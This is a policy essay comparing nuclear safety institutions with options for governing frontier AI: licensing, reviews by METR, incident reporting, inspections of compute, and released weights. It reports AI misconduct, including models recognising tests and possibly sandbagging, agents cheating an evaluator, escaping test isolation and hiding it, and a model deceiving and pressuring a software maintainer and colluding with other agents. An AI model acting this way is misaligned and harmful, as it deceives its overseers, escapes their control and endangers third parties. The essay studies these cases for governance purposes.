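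Tests in 2026 can measure how often a model completes a task, how far it gets, how long it takes and what it costs. A success proves the model has the ability, but a failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools. When AISI estimates the trend in how long a task models can handle, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text they process) per task. Without that limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The comparison with humans is also uncertain for long tasks, since only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them.

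Refusal rates look more like the failure rates that nuclear engineers collect for pumps and generators. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. At Astra's rate, a user making ten independent attempts would have about a six in ten chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), unless another safeguard stopped them.

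Even that calculation probably overstates how well the safeguard works. An attacker who finds a trick that works can repeat it and share it, whereas usually nobody is searching for the one condition in which a diesel generator fails to start. Nuclear risk assessments can leave out malicious acts, but an assessment of cyber misuse can't, because malicious acts are the risk it is meant to assess.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the model's responses mentioned this in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some situations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions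 tests, but Volkswagen had installed it deliberately and could remove it. An AI developer may not know how its model recognises a test, or whether the model is deliberately doing badly on one.

Numerical limits like the nuclear dose limits are therefore not yet possible for AI. But nuclear regulators also lack good measurements of some of the things they care about most. For example, operating experience cannot confirm that new reactors meet their core-melt targets, so designers also have to show that a plant stays safe when equipment fails. An AI standard could similarly require a developer to show, for instance, that its protections against cyber misuse still work if any one of them fails. AISI already does part of this when it tests with the safeguards switched off, which shows how much depends on them.

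### A scientific panel, but nobody to recommend limits

AI now has a counterpart to UNSCEAR, the UN committee that reviews the evidence on radiation. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts whose role is scientific rather than regulatory (UN News, 2026). The panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" in its preliminary report of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

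The panel's first brief, from 21 September, concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

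The brief finds that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. It gives no probability of a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, though it describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could choose from. UNSCEAR can leave recommendations to the ICRP, an independent commission founded almost 30 years before the IAEA, but no international body is responsible for turning the AI panel's findings into recommended limits.

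The panel works much faster than its predecessors in other fields. It published the brief about two months after the incident ended. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each full assessment, and radiation scientists have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out some drawbacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, and four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution.

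There is also less evidence to draw on. The panel's account of the incident relied on what the two companies had disclosed and on an investigation by the research group METR. UNSCEAR, by contrast, can compare studies of many groups of people in several countries. A standard based on a single incident could easily guard against the wrong thing.

Critics think this has already happened. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. Tucker and colleagues would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix. They also object to language that attributes humanlike motives to the agents, and to the panel's lack of openness.

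The panel partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. The panel is more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Requiring models to be isolated during testing would make sense on either view. The disagreement matters more for whether isolation is enough, because agents that understand their restrictions might plan around them. If the critics are right, ordinary security engineering may solve much of the problem.

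Governments need solid evidence to regulate AI but cannot get it as fast as the technology changes, according to GDN Online's account of the panel's July report. The ICRP dealt with the lack of evidence on low doses of radiation by assuming that they carry some risk. A similar body for AI could recommend, for example, that developers treat a dangerous ability as present until they can show it is absent. The scientific half of the nuclear model therefore carries over, but only if states also set up a body to recommend such rules.

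### Who would write the rules

National regulators staff the IAEA's committees, but most states have no AI body that could send a comparable expert. The international network of AI safety institutes had ten members when governments set it up in November 2024.

Even the capable institutes are only beginning to work like the nuclear committees. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A guide could draw on shared tests like this. But *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its own framework for evaluating the most capable models. States will find it hard to reach consensus on that framework's method while it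 remains secret.

Some secrecy can be justified because developers may train their models on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and its results then mean little. Radiation dose limits do not have this problem, since publishing a limit does not change how radiation affects the body. An AI standard would probably need public requirements and partly secret tests, which would make it harder for small states to check what they were agreeing to.

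The European Union has tried two other ways of finding drafters. Its AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For the models, the European Commission organised a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. For the high-risk uses, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to draft technical standards. Experts sent by national standards bodies do most of their committee's work.

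| | EU code of practice | EU technical standards | IAEA guide on safety culture (DS513) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main drafters | Independent experts | Experts from national standards bodies | IAEA staff and national regulators |
| Work began | September 2024 | May 2023 (request) | December 2019 (proposal) |
| Deadline | May 2025 | April 2025 | None in law |
| Result | Published July 2025 | Missed the deadline, new target the end of 2026 | In publication by March 2026 |

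The code took a little over nine months, about a third of the IAEA's minimum for a guide. It was two months late but appeared before the rules for models took effect in August 2025. Most leading developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The technical standards were so late that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. If the standards met their new target, they would have taken more than three and a half years, about as long as an IAEA standard.

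The code was quicker to write partly because its drafters left the hardest decisions to others. The safety chapter tells developers to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, decide in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable, and report serious incidents, but it does not specify how capable a model has to be before it becomes too dangerous. This makes the code more like an IAEA requirement than a detailed guide. The technical standards have to explain to many different companies how to satisfy a law in practice, and that takes longer regardless of who writes them.

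The experts could also read an objection and decline to act on it, whereas a standards committee has to work towards consensus. That speeds up drafting, but people then need another reason to accept the result. In Europe, the reason was that elected politicians had already passed the law and the Commission would judge whether the code was adequate. An international body would have no such law behind it. Independent experts could still write its guides quickly, but governments would probably insist on approving the requirements themselves, as they do at the IAEA.

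### One model, countless uses

A power reactor makes electricity, and its designers can list the events that might start an accident. But people use a single AI model to write essays, run software and look for flaws in computer networks. Nobody can list every use in advance, so writing a separate standard for each use would never cover them all.

The IAEA's standards cover hospital machines, transport packages, mines and waste stores as well as reactors, which weakens the contrast with AI. Drafters of AI standards could copy the IAEA's mix of general and specialised volumes, putting duties for every capable model in the general volumes and rules for particular uses, such as medicine, in the specialised ones.

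The general duties could apply to the developer and the model rather than to each use. Whatever customers use a model for, its developer can test it for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft and monitor its use. The EU's rules for models take this approach and impose extra duties on models that could cause widespread harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. GPT-4 and many later models have exceeded that threshold, but the Commission can update it without a new act of parliament.

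If rules attach to the model, their writers still have to decide what to test for. Radiation is a single kind of hazard, while a model might help someone build a weapon, deceive voters or break into a bank. The EU code lists four main risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each needs its own tests and experts, so where nuclear standards have one requirement, AI standards might need four.

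Developer rules also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A regulator can close a reactor decades after it started up, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and users can remove its safeguards. On cyber tests in 2025, these open-weight models trailed the most capable models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since found smaller gaps. AISI has not established whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, a state that regulates only its own developers could have less than a year before a developer elsewhere releases a model with similar abilities.

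## Whether AI developers could be reviewed and held to rules the same way

Countries could copy nuclear incident reporting for AI almost unchanged, but they would have to adapt licensing, outside reviews and the offer of technology in return for good behaviour. The solidarity among nuclear operators probably won't carry over, because AI developers compete with each other far more directly. Most of these methods work much worse once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

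### Who could refuse a licence

Nuclear reviewers can leave enforcement to a national regulator that has the power to refuse a licence or shut down a plant. Few countries have an authority with similar powers over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

China comes closest. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The assessment is mostly about forbidden content, especially political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

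Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and have a dangerous model taken off the EU market. But the EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so these powers are more like the power to close a reactor than the power to block its construction.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no federal licence for AI models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant paid more than $33 million over a corroded reactor lid.

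The federal government relies on promises. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

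1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved.

The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

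All four layers are the kind of work a nuclear operator does itself or pays others to do, not the work of a regulator. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can presumably hire a different auditor next time, and auditors have no common standard to apply. Shipping has a similar weakness, since shipowners pay the firms that certify their ships.

The Accord could still help prepare for a law. A regulator can do little with a company that keeps no records of its own controls, and the Accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. But the companies will try to influence any such law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin about a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block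 a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled this better, but he defended its overall record.

A licence for AI would also have to apply before a model is released. A reactor is harmless until it has fuel, so a regulator can leave its final approval until fuel is about to be loaded. An AI model can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it, as several did in 2026. The regulator would therefore need a say over how companies test new models and use them internally, as well as over public releases.

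### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit research group, has done the closest thing to a nuclear review mission at an AI developer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It had raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

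Three METR researchers then reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples made them think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

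A nuclear regulator would probably have sent back a safety case like this, whereas METR could only publish its opinion. The operator has to prove that its plant is safe, so the regulator can refuse a licence because the evidence is weak, even if it suspects that the plant is fine.

In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether models could automate research. There too, it accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion as well.

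The table compares the October review with an IRRS mission, in which the IAEA reviews a country's nuclear regulator:

| | IRRS mission | METR's October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A regulator and the laws behind it | One part of a developer's risk report |
| Reviewers | 12 to 21 experts, none from the host country | Three METR researchers |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and watching inspectors at work | The internal risk report |
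| Yardstick | IAEA safety standards | The developer's own claims |
| Host's power over the result | Can correct facts and keep the report restricted | Could redact or veto the review, but did neither |

Anthropic's veto matters less than the lack of a common standard, because a government can also keep an IRRS report from the public. An IRRS team can point to a requirement that a country has not met, while METR could say that Anthropic's argument was weak but not that the company had broken a rule. Another reviewer, looking at another company, might also judge evidence by different criteria.

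The reviewers now have much better access. In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Amodei wants every frontier developer to do this and has compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They are there all year, so they can notice things that a visiting team would miss.

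Better access has not given the public much more to read. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

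This kind of secrecy is easier to accept in nuclear power because the American regulator's inspectors can read the industry's confidential reviews. The US government has no comparable right to read what Anthropic redacted, so if METR misjudges the evidence, nobody outside the company is well placed to notice.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it also shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

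The complaint about authority is correct, but it applies equally to every IAEA review mission. Nuclear reviewers also tend to know the people they review. METR has less financial reason to please Anthropic than the auditors hired under the Accord will have to please their clients, because it does at least some of its work for Anthropic unpaid, as METR (2026) noted when it tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could edit METR's published summary of that test.

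METR also works much faster than the IAEA. The October review appeared about two months after the risk report, whereas a country may wait two or three years for an IRRS mission. AI reviews must be fast because a new model may replace the one under review within months. Reviews can therefore carry over to AI if governments supply what METR lacks, chiefly a common standard for judging companies and a regulator who can read the full findings and act on them.

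### How the July 2026 incident became public

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

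AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

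AISI's account is about as good as a nuclear incident report, covering what happened, why, and what the institute changed afterwards. Some of the causes were AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI had also been too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the tests specifically for this kind of behaviour. The faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

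In October, AISI and Anthropic published further investigations on the same day. AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although when asked separately the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", which is an unusual thing for a company to say about its own product.

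Anthropic had been slower to notice some incidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records, but it did not notice a fourth case, which dated from January, until August, when staff were collecting records to show to METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search done later. The first stage covered about 481 million records, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

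The same outside company had built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests. This is exactly the sort of problem that an incident database is for, as the faulty valve at Three Mile Island showed. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time, a report could have warned everyone else who tests models this way, including AISI, six months before its own incident. (A warning might not have been enough, because AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose.)

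Companies are not the best judges of their own incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic attributed its incidents to the faulty setup, not to misaligned goals, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two problems with the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is why nuclear regulators usually make their own inquiries after a serious event.

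States could adopt nuclear incident reporting for AI with few changes, and the 2026 reports show that useful reporting is possible without a treaty. The hardest question would be which events to include. California's law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a near miss like AISI's would probably not count. The nuclear severity scale does count near misses, such as the one at Davis-Besse. By that standard, AISI's incident would deserve attention even though the attacks failed, because in several cases only an alert human stopped them.

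### Whether rivals would share their secrets

Fear of a shared disaster is one reason nuclear operators tell each other embarrassing things. Another is that most American power companies were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company in Florida lost no customers if one in Ohio learned to run its reactor better.

AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and much of their value comes from what they know about training models. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to keep information from its competitors. It would be very unlikely to let OpenAI engineers spend two weeks in its offices, as INPO's reviewers do at rival companies' plants, so reviewers would have to come from independent groups such as METR. These groups need people who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for the developers or have friends who do. The problem Gyges raised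 about social ties will therefore be hard to fix.

AI developers suffer to some extent from each other's accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models reached systems outside their tests. Mascellino connects these disclosures to the part of the Accord on unintended hacking, which applies to all six signatories, including the three that had reported no such incidents. A much worse accident could bring strict laws for all developers. But customers who lose faith in one company's model can switch to another's the same day, so an accident could also help that company's rivals.

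A nuclear operator can be safe without having the most advanced reactor, but competition also affects how AI companies think about safety. Amodei argues that a company which develops AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and does so far more effectively if it is among the leaders. He may be right, but his argument gives even a safety-minded company a reason not to fall behind. After the Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the remarks that Amodei accepts the company could have handled better.

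The companies do cooperate when it requires little of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and security flaws. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let the same outside organization, METR, examine them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies and found that the redactions mostly did not affect its conclusions.

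This suggests that companies will share news of incidents and flaws more readily than details of how they train their models. AI developers also lack a joint insurer like the American nuclear industry's, which can charge careless companies more. Solidarity like the nuclear industry's therefore seems a poor basis for AI safety unless governments require companies to share information.

### What inspectors could count

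Critics of international inspections are right that a model's software is easy to copy once it has been trained, but Belfield is also right that the equipment for training it is hard to hide.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as GPT-4 took. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 chips (10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶)). That many chips need their own building and a large power supply, and their supplier would know where they went. Once trained, even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a large hard drive and can run on a single server with about eight chips.

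Inspectors could therefore hope to find large training runs, but not every copy of the resulting models. A count of chips could miss some, since people have smuggled Nvidia chips into China despite US export controls, and even a complete count would not show what the chips were being used for. Uranium is easier in this respect because the material inspectors count is itself the danger.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked in detail at how such checks might work. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in safeguards and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how hard each would be technically, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

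| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear programmes | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Extra reports by developers on incidents, misuse and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

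The database scores well because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version automatically collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check the entries for the countries they cover. The easiest tools to introduce are those that depend on what companies already publish. The hardware list scores badly because it needs an international body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists yet. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on counting chips to solve the copying problem.

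Krawec's most useful finding may be how the IAEA combines its tools. It compares what a state declares with what inspectors see and what appears in public sources, so a false declaration has to match all the other evidence to go undetected. An AI agency could likewise compare a developer's reports with its electricity use and chip purchases, even if each source alone were unreliable.

### What happens after a breach

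After inspectors detect a breach, someone still has to stop it. Wasil examines cases from weapons control, where inspectors have much stronger powers than the IAEA's safety staff, and finds that the response to a breach always depended on powerful governments. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left the deal two years later.

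The international chemical weapons inspectorate can start a special inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after it found the country in breach, but in the UN Security Council Russia protected Syria from stricter measures. Wasil concludes that countries should expect compliance to rise and fall and value an agreement for the time it gives them.

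The problem would be worse for AI, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and each can veto a Security Council resolution. An agency that relied on the Council would have no power over those developers.

The 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues could avoid this problem by certifying countries rather than inspecting companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, much as the United States restricts foreign airlines, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. Each government would still oversee its own companies, which governments tend to prefer, and no Security Council vote would be needed.

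But trade in AI is harder to control than air traffic. Airport staff can check where an aircraft is registered, but customs officers cannot tell which AI model helped write the software in a car. The threat of losing foreign sales would also work best on countries that depend on them and have no frontier developers of their own. Few governments would stop buying American or Chinese products over a failed AI review, and both countries could retaliate.

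A large market can achieve some of this alone. The EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model sold there, wherever the developer is based, and most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice. Trager's scheme therefore looks adaptable if it starts with AI services, which a regulator can identify, and leaves out goods merely made with the help of AI.

### What released weights change

All of these schemes become weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights:

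| Scheme | If the developer keeps the weights | If it releases them |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator can order changes or withdraw the model later | Only the decision before release counts |
| Outside review | Reviewers can judge the model together with its safeguards | They have to assume that users will remove the safeguards |
| Incident reports | The developer can find misuse in its own records | Nobody has records of all the users |
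| Trade restrictions | A government can block a foreign service | People can still download and pass on copies |
| Access as a reward | The supplier can end access after a breach | The recipient keeps the model |

Releasing a model's weights publicly weakens licensing the most, because a regulator that approves the release by mistake can't reverse it. The regulator would have to set a much higher standard for these models, and their developers would object that it was protecting competitors that keep their weights private. Incident reporting is affected least, because victims and security researchers can still report what they see.

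Some protections can survive a model's release, at least for a while. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to extract. AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and found it effective, though the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

When a model's weights are released, reviewers can also examine it without asking for access or accepting redactions, which helps them find dangers but not contain them.

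### Whether access to AI could reward compliance

Countries that receive technical assistance from the IAEA must follow its safety standards in return, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a larger exchange of the same kind. Krawec suggests that AI may have an equivalent but leaves the question to others.

The United States briefly planned something similar. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. A country could roughly double its limit by agreeing to American conditions, mainly on security and export controls. The rule would have set up a bargain between one supplier and its customers, but the new Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect.

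AI suits this kind of bargain better than nuclear technology does in one respect, because a supplier can withdraw access to a model. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada could not take the reactor back. A company that offers a model over the internet can see who uses it and cut them off within minutes, so access to models is a safer reward than a shipment of chips.

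It is also a weaker one, because most countries can already buy access to the leading models and the companies want the customers. An agency could offer only extras, such as free computing power, early access to defensive tools or help with local languages. If governments instead threatened to withhold ordinary access, they would hurt their own companies' sales, and a country that lost access could switch to a model with released weights that was a few months behind the leading ones.

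The larger problem is that the bargain offers little to the countries that most need to be reviewed. Nuclear assistance went to countries that lacked the technology and might misuse it. The greatest danger from AI currently comes from the most capable models, and the countries that develop them don't need assistance, so an offer of access to AI gives the United States and China no reason to accept outside reviews.

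Assistance could do more for countries that mainly use AI. The IAEA has helped such countries build radiation regulators since the 1990s. A similar programme for AI could pay for a small national office that tests models before hospitals or power grids rely on them and reports incidents to other countries.
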